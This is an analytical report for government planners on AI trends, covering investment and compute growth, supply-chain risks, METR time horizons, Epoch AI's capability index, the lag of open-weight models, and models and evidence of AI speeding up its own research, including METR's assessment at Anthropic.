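The table starts with investment of $730 billion in 2026, the middle of the range announced by the four biggest investors (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft). Epoch AI found that investment by these four and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, and the cash from their operations by about 23%. The two were roughly equal by late 2026, so the table starts cash at $730 billion too. Its other assumptions are that world output is $120 trillion and grows by 5% a year including inflation, and that all the investment goes into AI data centers at $38 billion per gigawatt, Epoch AI's estimate of the upfront cost.

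| | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $0.73 trillion | $6.1 trillion | $87 trillion |
| Cash from operations | $0.73 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| Investment as a share of world output | 0.6% | 4.2% | 47% |
| New data center capacity in that year | 19 GW | 160 GW | 2,300 GW |

The 2030 column is hard to believe and the 2035 column is absurd. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average, and the world about 3,500. In 2030 alone, the companies would have to add about 160 gigawatts of capacity, nearly a third of American consumption. McKinsey projects that data center demand could reach 156 gigawatts by then, according to The Information. At the $50 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia's chief executive has mentioned, the companies would add about 120 gigawatts, which is still hard to believe.

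Revenue from AI could pay for some of this. OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year in October (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Adding Anthropic's $81 billion gives $131 billion, less than a fifth of what the four companies are investing. But revenue is growing much faster than investment. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. If it kept quadrupling every year, it would exceed world output by 2032, so the revenue trend has to break too.

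The date of the slowdown depends on how much the world is willing to invest. If the limit is 2% of world output, investment growing by 70% a year passes it in 2029. Raising the limit fivefold, to 10%, delays this by only about three years, to 2032. The growth rate matters more, because at 40% a year investment wouldn't reach 10% of world output until 2036. A planner can be fairly sure that today's growth rate won't last until 2035, even without knowing whether it will end in 2027 or 2032.

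The main exception would be a world in which AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Epoch AI has built an economic model of such a world, GATE, in which investment in AI takes more than a fifth of yearly output (Epoch AI, 2026). Epoch AI doesn't treat this as a forecast, and in its analysis of lead times it doubts the model's result that the world should already be investing $25 trillion in AI.

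That analysis predicts a gentler slowdown. Investors prefer to expand in steps and see how each pays off, but bigger steps take longer. Epoch AI guessed that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, which would delay a company's first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. It said the effect might be only half as large. So far there is little sign of it at the leading companies. The analysis started from growth of 2.2 times a year at OpenAI, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* now puts growth in compute spending at 3 times a year for OpenAI and 4 times for Anthropic. Growth in the computing power of new chips may have slowed a little since 2024, but Epoch AI doesn't find the change statistically significant.

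Compute would keep growing even if spending slowed. If companies spent the same amount every year and chips kept improving at the present rate, each year's purchases would still add about 50% more computing power than the previous year's.

### Getting the same ability from less compute

Algorithmic efficiency improves as researchers find better designs and training methods, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measures this improvement using models from 2012 to 2023. It fits a scaling law in which the same amount of compute counts for more in later years, and finds that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. Over five years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 20 at the slow end of that interval and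 about 4,000 at the fast end.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations from the same period in small models. Together with others from the literature, these innovations reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 100, while the earlier estimate implied a factor of about 20,000. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs grows with compute. A single rate of progress may therefore be misleading, since a company with huge training runs can gain far more from a new method than a university can.

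In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler argues that such savings undermine predictions based on scarce compute and strategies that rely on controlling it. He is right about fixed limits. Suppose an ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026, and a government restricts runs of that size. If the number required halves every eight months, a developer could reach the same ability in 2031 with about 5 × 10²³ operations. Even at the slow end of the interval, it would take 5 × 10²⁴, far below the limit.

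His argument is weaker against claims about who will be ahead. A company with ten times more compute than its rivals can usually adopt the same improvements, and may gain more from them. But if a rival keeps its method secret, counting chips won't reveal any resulting change in the ranking.

Counting raw computing power can also understate progress in chips, because how fast a chip runs a model depends on its memory and connections as well as its arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

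### What could break the trend

TSMC's most advanced factories are mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war or blockade could cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that replacing that supply with new factories would take four to five years. Existing chips would keep running, so total compute would level off before it fell. Memory production is also concentrated. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the category that includes the fast memory used in AI chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes this fast memory as an increasingly binding constraint.

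Export controls mainly affect who gets the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the US has received 72% of the world's AI compute since then. China's share is about 10%, even counting its own production. A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. These figures are consistent with the controls having held China back, but American companies also spent far more, so the figures don't show how much the controls contributed. As long as demand exceeds supply, Nvidia will sell the chips it can't sell in China to buyers elsewhere, and the world total will change little.

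Investors can change their minds faster than companies can build factories. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected from trends that Alphabet, Google's parent company, would invest more than its operations brought in starting in early 2027, and that Meta would do so starting in the third quarter of 2027. Both companies already had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald, although a fine and a large inventory bill added to Alphabet's shortfall. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after it published its results (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). But it had also missed forecasts for revenue and profit, so the spending may not have been the main cause.

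Companies can borrow to cover the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction program that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion, and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck. The loan terms partly support both views. Investors lent $24 billion at 5.75% after the chip supplier Broadcom promised to absorb part of any loss. They wanted 8.5% on another $4.5 billion that had no such promise and would be repaid last. Money is available, but much of it depends on guarantees from companies that sell the equipment. In a downturn, these companies would lose sales and have to pay out on their guarantees at the same time.

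Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said that small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound so quickly that the range of outcomes one to two years ahead is very wide, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026). A data center takes about that long to build, so the company has to order capacity before it knows whether it will have the customers to pay for it.

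Local opposition is a slower threat. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centers. Opponents of the data centers complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

Such votes are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere, because a measure usually gets onto the ballot only where people have organized against data centers. A developer that loses in one town can try the next, though it may have to start again on permits and a power connection. Local defeats could delay many projects without much reducing the number built nationally. Statewide bans in places with many data centers, such as Virginia or Texas, would be far more serious. Planners could treat bills proposing such bans as an early warning, since legislatures debate them in public before they become law.

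## Trends in measured AI capability and where they broke

Chips, power and money are inputs, but a government planning around AI mostly wants to know what the models will be able to do. The two best-known measures of that are METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). Both trends changed slope in 2024, although each looks straight enough on a chart to extrapolate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

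*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current four-step procedure for measuring it.

1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has succeeded or tried, a researcher estimates the length.
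2. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. The suite has 228 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours.
3. METR fits a curve for each model, *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*. The value of *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The value of β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
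4. METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

With *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6, roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on 1.2-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 20% on 120-hour tasks.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. It doesn't imply that the model could replace an employee for a day and a half, since METR's tasks are self-contained and the people it times know nothing about the project beforehand. The 50% success rate at the horizon is also an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

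### How Epoch AI builds its index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. At first every model scores near zero, and later every new model scores near 100%, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers call this saturation. Epoch AI gets around it by combining results from many benchmarks, with the same statistical methods examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

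The formula is *score* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))). *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α were 0.1, a model ten points above that difficulty would score 73%. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. Suppose models X and Y have both taken an easy benchmark, and Y and Z have both taken a hard one. Y's results link the two benchmarks, so X and Z get comparable ratings without taking the same test.

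The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and an earlier version gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. A model that scores 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one that scores 130, and only differences between scores might be meaningful.

### Three metrics sped up and one did not

In April 2026 Epoch AI used four metrics to test whether progress had accelerated. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch's staff built the other two, one from several math benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

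The staff fitted eight kinds of curve to each metric. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. To compare the curves, the staff fitted each one to the data up to a cutoff, such as June 2024 for the ECI, and measured its prediction error over the following six months. They then added the next data point and repeated the test.

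A single straight line was not the best fit for the ECI, the time horizon or the math index. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit best overall, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves fit individual metrics about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

Capability trends that look alike over a few months can differ greatly over a decade, which matters for long-range plans. Suppose one hypothetical curve for the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year and another rises by 14*t* + *t*² points after *t* years. After six months they differ by a quarter of a point, far less than the error in any model's score. After ten years the gains are 140 and 240 points. Epoch AI's longest test looked only twelve months ahead, so it is good evidence that progress sped up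 but can't distinguish between curves like these.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in the trend.

### How fast a small disagreement grows

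METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table extends each rate from the update's estimate of a 320-minute horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after five years | Reaches one working year |
|---|---|---|---|
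| 196 days | 19 hours | 1.7 working years | mid-2030 |
| 131 days | 37 hours | 42 working years | end of 2028 |
| 89 days | 92 hours | about 4,000 working years | end of 2027 |

The projections with doubling times of 196 and 131 days differ by a factor of 1.9 after one year and about 25 after five. Two doubling times *d*₁ and *d*₂ give horizons that differ by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*₁ − *t*/*d*₂) after *t* days, so the disagreement grows exponentially. A planner who uses only the trend since 2023 still faces this problem, because METR's 95% interval for that doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, and projections from the two ends differ by a factor of about 50 after five years.

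Projected dates are less sensitive to the choice of rate than projected levels are. Across the three rates, the projected horizon in late 2030 varies by a factor of more than 2,000, but the date when it reaches one working year varies by only two and a half years. Provided that the trend doesn't break again, a planner will get a more useful answer by asking when AI might reach a particular level than by asking what level it will reach in a particular year.

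For forecasting, errors in the time horizons matter less than errors in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human task times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but with a doubling every 131 days, that would shift a forecast date by only about five months. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

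That result accounts for errors in timing people but not for the choice of tasks. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models had not changed. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Progress has already outpaced the slowest projection. In April 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI calculated that models would manage 40-hour tasks in 2027 if the time horizon kept doubling every six or seven months. By November 2026, METR's revised chart put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). That is close to the 37 hours in the middle row of the table, but well below the 100 hours or more that Cotra guessed for the end of the year in *I underestimated AI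 capabilities (again)*. It is only one result, from a revised set of tasks. Faisal also gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so the rate has changed again.

The ECI allows a similar check. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023. At 6 points a year, Epoch AI's rate for models without reasoning, the best score in November 2026 would have been about 148. The first reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 136.6 in September 2024, and at 14 points a year the best score in November 2026 would have been about 167. The actual record was 174, held by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 newsletter.

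The old line was 26 points too low, which is nearly two years of progress at the new rate. The new line was about 7 points too low, or six months. Some of the error depends on the starting point. A planner who started from o1 in December 2024 would have projected 169. Epoch AI also refits the index as results come in, which can slightly shift older scores, but there is no sign of a change of scale in the records since June (162.5, then 169 and 174).

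From June to November the record rose about twice as fast as the 14-point trend. This could be a second break, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a similar change inside one company. But five months is a short period, and measuring up to the day of a new record exaggerates the pace.

### When models outgrow the test

In May 2026 METR added a warning to its time-horizon chart that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The test suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours and only 31 of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31, and the lengths of the rest were estimated. Judging by tasks with both a measured and an estimated length, about one length estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four.

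With so few hard tasks, results on the easy ones can distort the estimate. When METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the same model's horizon by 40%, to about seven hours. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of optimization problems suited the model unusually well.

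Other tests have the same problem. One group measured how long a task models can do without writing out any intermediate reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, their median forecast was that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that this model is probably at 15 to 40 minutes, so the forecast for 2030 came roughly true within months. The range is wide because the model had nearly saturated the test, which also made it impossible to measure how far the model had exceeded the forecast.

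METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks take longer to write, and timing even one person on a month-long task takes a month. If the horizon doubles every four months, a test that takes a year to prepare would need tasks eight times as long as models could complete at the start of that year to match the models available at the end.

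This weakens capability thresholds as signposts. A government that planned to act when the horizon reached 40 hours would have had no reliable reading after it passed 16 hours until the test was revised. It could choose a lower threshold or pay for harder tests well before it needs them.

### Whether the break was in the models or the tests

Some critics doubt that anyone can say how fast AI capability is growing, because it has no natural unit. Nobody knows whether ten ECI points are the same increase in ability at 130 as at 160, because the spacing comes largely from the S-shaped formula Epoch AI assumes. A different one might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

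Hours are a real unit, but a model's time horizon in hours need not be proportional to its ability. If it were, the increase from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to twelve for Opus 4.6, in under three months, would have been a bigger advance than all previous AI research. Critics suggest that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so exponential growth in the time horizon may reflect only steady improvement in ability.

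The 2024 break may be an artifact of how the tests were put together. Many of the benchmarks added to the ECI since then test math, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separate models more sharply than older ones. METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones, which may also separate models more sharply. Steady progress would then look faster once models reached the newer or longer tests. If so, the two metrics agree because they share a flaw, and their agreement isn't independent evidence that progress sped up.

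There is some evidence for this kind of distortion. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that AI systems have hardly more trouble with 30-minute tasks than with 2-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in February 2025, so models passed through most of the easier range just when the trend seemed to accelerate.

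The fast growth continued after models had passed the easy stretch of tasks. The time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days, and the easy stretch can't explain that rise. A critic could still say that longer tasks in general exaggerate progress. Settling the matter would take a single test of consistent quality from easy to hard, with results for many models from before and after 2024. WeirdML comes closest to this and shows no break in the trend, which fits the critics' explanation as well as Epoch AI's.

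Planners' best reply is that they don't need a unit of capability. A company that buys software pays for hours of work, and models moved from hour-long to day-long programming tasks faster than the earlier trend implied, regardless of what that means for their underlying ability. This argument supports using the time horizon to describe performance on tasks like METR's, but not treating either chart as a measure of AI in general.

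### How far open-weight models trail

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models might be steadier than either trend, because both sides draw on much the same research. Comparing each leading open model with the first closed model to match its score in Epoch AI's table gives the gap.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First closed model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
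| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 month |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 months |

The lag varies, and these figures understate it because they measure each open model on its release day. The day before Kimi K3 came out, the best open model in the table was GLM-5.2, at a level that a closed model had reached eight months earlier. The next day, Kimi K3 cut the lag to four months. Its score is uncertain, and the 90% interval corresponds to a lag of three to seven months.

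How far open models lag also depends on the subject. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model was about three months behind on general benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports about twice that lag in hacking and computer security.

A planner can't use any of these as a fixed number, but the lag has stayed under a year on all of them, even through the switch to reasoning models, so a year is a useful upper bound. If a closed model can help people break into computer systems, and its developer prevents this by monitoring customers, a government should assume that a model of similar ability, with no such monitoring, will be free to download within about a year of the closed model's release.

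The bound depends on companies continuing to release open models. Most of the leading ones are Chinese, and they could stop for commercial reasons or on government orders. Raschka puts the best American open model about six months behind, so losing the Chinese models would roughly double the lag on general benchmarks rather than end the pattern. The comparison also covers only publicly available models. Closed developers may have stronger unreleased models, and the lag behind those could be longer.

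### Work that a program can check, and work that it can't

The metrics on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning also works best in these areas, because a developer can reward a model millions of times without paying anyone to read its work. A program can't check in the same way whether a model has chosen a good research question or judged an argument well.

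*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the important findings. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on these tasks. The two are almost level on the ECI, Epoch AI's own capability index, so the index didn't predict which would be more useful to Epoch AI.

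When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In earlier METR research, models' results also dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

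Staff at both organizations judged work in their own specialty by their own high standards, which weakens these results. Two of the Claude models did reach the level of a paid contractor when analyzing a data center, and a model that falls short of an expert employee may still be good enough for many buyers.

The gap is better evidence of the order in which abilities improve than of a trend. There is good reason to expect models to improve first on tasks that are easy to check, and the evidence so far supports this. But these scores come from a single season, with no comparable series for earlier models, so they can't show whether the gap is widening or closing. Developers could also train models to grade open-ended work well enough to replace a checking program, and progress on that work would then start to resemble progress on tasks a program can check. A ministry that wants AI to draft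 legislation or advise on treatment can't use the coding trends to predict when models will be ready. It can start collecting examples of that work now and have specialists grade each new generation of models on them, which would give it a trend of its own in a few years.

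## Models of AI speeding up its own development

Growth in the time horizon and the ECI sped up in 2024, and progress may have sped up again from about October 2025. One possible reason is that AI now does much of the work of improving AI. If so, a planner can't simply extend the capability trend, because each improvement changes the speed of the next. Researchers have built mathematical models of this feedback loop. In 2026 outsiders also saw, for the first time, internal data from a company where the loop may already be operating.

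### The simplest equation

Let *S* be software (or algorithmic) efficiency relative to some starting date. If *S* is 10, a training run achieves what ten times the compute would have achieved before. Economists who study research often use an equation like this one:

*S*′ = *R* × *S*^(1−β)

*S*′ is the yearly increase in *S*, *R* is research effort, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. (It is unrelated to the β in the scaling laws.) Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate:

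*g* = *R* / *S*^β

If β is 0.5, a developer whose software has become four times as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. If people do all the research and their effort grows at a steady rate *n*, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at *n*/β.

AI changes this because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so research effort rises with *S*. Suppose *R* = *kS*^α, where *k* is a constant and α is usually below 1 because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The growth rate is then *g* = *kS*^(α−β), and there are three cases:

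- If α is greater than β, each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one needs, and growth accelerates.
- If α equals β, the two effects balance and growth stays exponential.
- If α is less than β, the growth rate fades, although the software keeps improving.

If efficiency initially grows at rate *g*₀, its level after *t* years is (1 − (α−β)*g*₀*t*)^(−1/(α−β)). If α equals β, efficiency grows exponentially. In the table, efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and β is fixed at 0.5.

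| Years | α = 0.6 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 times | 5 times | 4.4 times |
| 3 | 730 times | 125 times | 51 times |
| 5 | 12 million times | 3,125 times | 370 times |

In the first column, efficiency becomes infinite after 6.2 years, so the equation must stop applying before then. The first and last columns differ by 30% after one year and by a factor of more than 30,000 after five. A planner would have to know α and β to within about a tenth to choose between them, but researchers' guesses for β alone range from 0.3 to 1.

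### What holds the loop back

Suppose a research project takes one week of coding and one week of everything else. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, the project still takes a week, so output doubles but faster coding can't raise it further. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When AI does a fraction *f* of the work in almost no time, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*), or 10 for 90% of the work and 100 for 99%. Late in the process, automating one more percentage point can matter more than automating the first half did, because going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed-up from 50 to 100.

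Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A common way to model this is to multiply labor and compute, each raised to a power. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research has suggested that research speeds up by (labor)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. Under this formula, doubling the speed of all researchers without adding chips would speed up research by a factor of 1.46, and making them ten times faster would speed it up by a factor of only 3.5.

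These formulas differ in how much one input can make up for a shortage of another. Amdahl's law allows no substitution between tasks. The second formula allows some, since researchers who are short of chips can run smaller experiments or think harder before running a large one. People disagree about how much research labor can substitute for chips, partly because nobody has ever had ten times as much labor with the same supply of chips.

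### Four models of the loop

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published an influential model of AI takeoff in 2023. It started from a guess at the training compute needed for AI that could do every cognitive task, and a second guess at how much less would be needed for AI that could do a fifth of them. It then simulated investment, chips and software research to estimate how long it would take to get from the less capable AI to the more capable one. Davidson's median estimate was about three years. Both guesses concerned systems that nobody had built, so the estimate was not much more certain than the guesses.

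Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts a similar account of AI development inside a model of the whole economy. Investment buys chips and research, which automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. A hypothetical planner sets spending to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Users can change the costs of expanding quickly, the limits on hardware, and how much economic output depends on tasks that AI can't yet do. The model leaves out the supply of training data and assumes a fixed list of tasks.

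The AI Futures Model, from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, describes AI research in more detail, separating coding from research taste, the judgment needed to pick problems and experiments. In the model, AI first automates coding, and then superhuman taste speeds up progress again. One of its 33 parameters, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

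Because of that sensitivity, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, wrote a version with eight parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines the growth equation above with Amdahl's law and ignores time horizons. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that this share rises along an S-shaped curve as compute and software improve. Most of the inputs were educated guesses, and the work took about 15 hours. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032, and in most runs research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's level.

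| Model | Main inputs | Main output | Important parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Investment, chips, software research | Years from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks | Compute needed for full automation, and how much less is enough for 20% |
| *GATE* | Investment, hardware and software research | Automation, output and investment over time | Compute needed for full automation, substitution between tasks, cost of expanding quickly |
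| AI Futures Model | Time horizons, compute, staff, research taste | Dates for automated coding and superintelligence | Whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially |
| METR's simpler model | Growth of compute, staff and software, share of tasks automated | Date of 99% automation of AI research | β, and how quickly automation follows capability |

In all four models, AI speeds up research well before it can do all of it, the tasks it can't do limit the speedup, and more compute means faster progress. Almost any model of AI speeding up its own development would give these results. But the four models aren't independent. Kwa's is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and Davidson's model and *GATE* both convert compute and software into a share of tasks automated. No one has properly tested the models on past data, either. Kwa thinks the simplified model probably can't be tested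 on data from before 2026, because there was so little automation before 2025.

The models disagree about whether AI ever automates everything. In the AI Futures Model, AI can eventually do all the coding, whereas in Kwa's model automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. By Amdahl's law, automating 99% of the work limits the speed-up to a factor of 100, while full automation removes that limit, so the last percentage point matters a lot. No current data can show whether automation will become complete.

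In Kwa's model, progress can also be enormous even if the loop can't sustain itself. With staff and compute fixed, growth accelerates only if α*v* is greater than β, where *v* measures how quickly automation follows capability. In Kwa's ranges, α*v* is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so the loop alone would fade in every run. The large gains depend on compute, which Kwa assumes will grow by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

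Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. One reader thought the model far too confident. Kwa's "wall" is a case where growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and nobody finds new methods worth spending on. Planners can't dismiss this case, because spending on chips can't keep growing at today's rate much beyond 2030.

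### What METR found inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment METR published on November 5, 2026, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

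METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

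When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case the headline figure exaggerates the company's speed-up. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which wouldn't affect the headline figure much. A planner who cares about AI in general should probably give 1.4 more weight than most of the news coverage did.

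Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that data on released models alone could be read as showing a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no other change in pace. Including unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

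METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress doubled from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit. Progress without AI would have been about 1.2 units, so AI would be multiplying the pace by roughly 1.7, which is less than the overall doubling.

Outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. The conclusion therefore depends more on METR's judgment than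 on published data. METR had no obvious incentive to exaggerate, but its staff could still be wrong.

The finding also affects Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Different analyses of the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so a threshold of 2 is a poor marker because people can dispute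 indefinitely whether progress has crossed it.

### How much faster the researchers are working

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through both better software and more training compute. If software used to provide between half and two thirds of the growth, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, software progress must become 2.5 to 3 times faster to double the overall pace.

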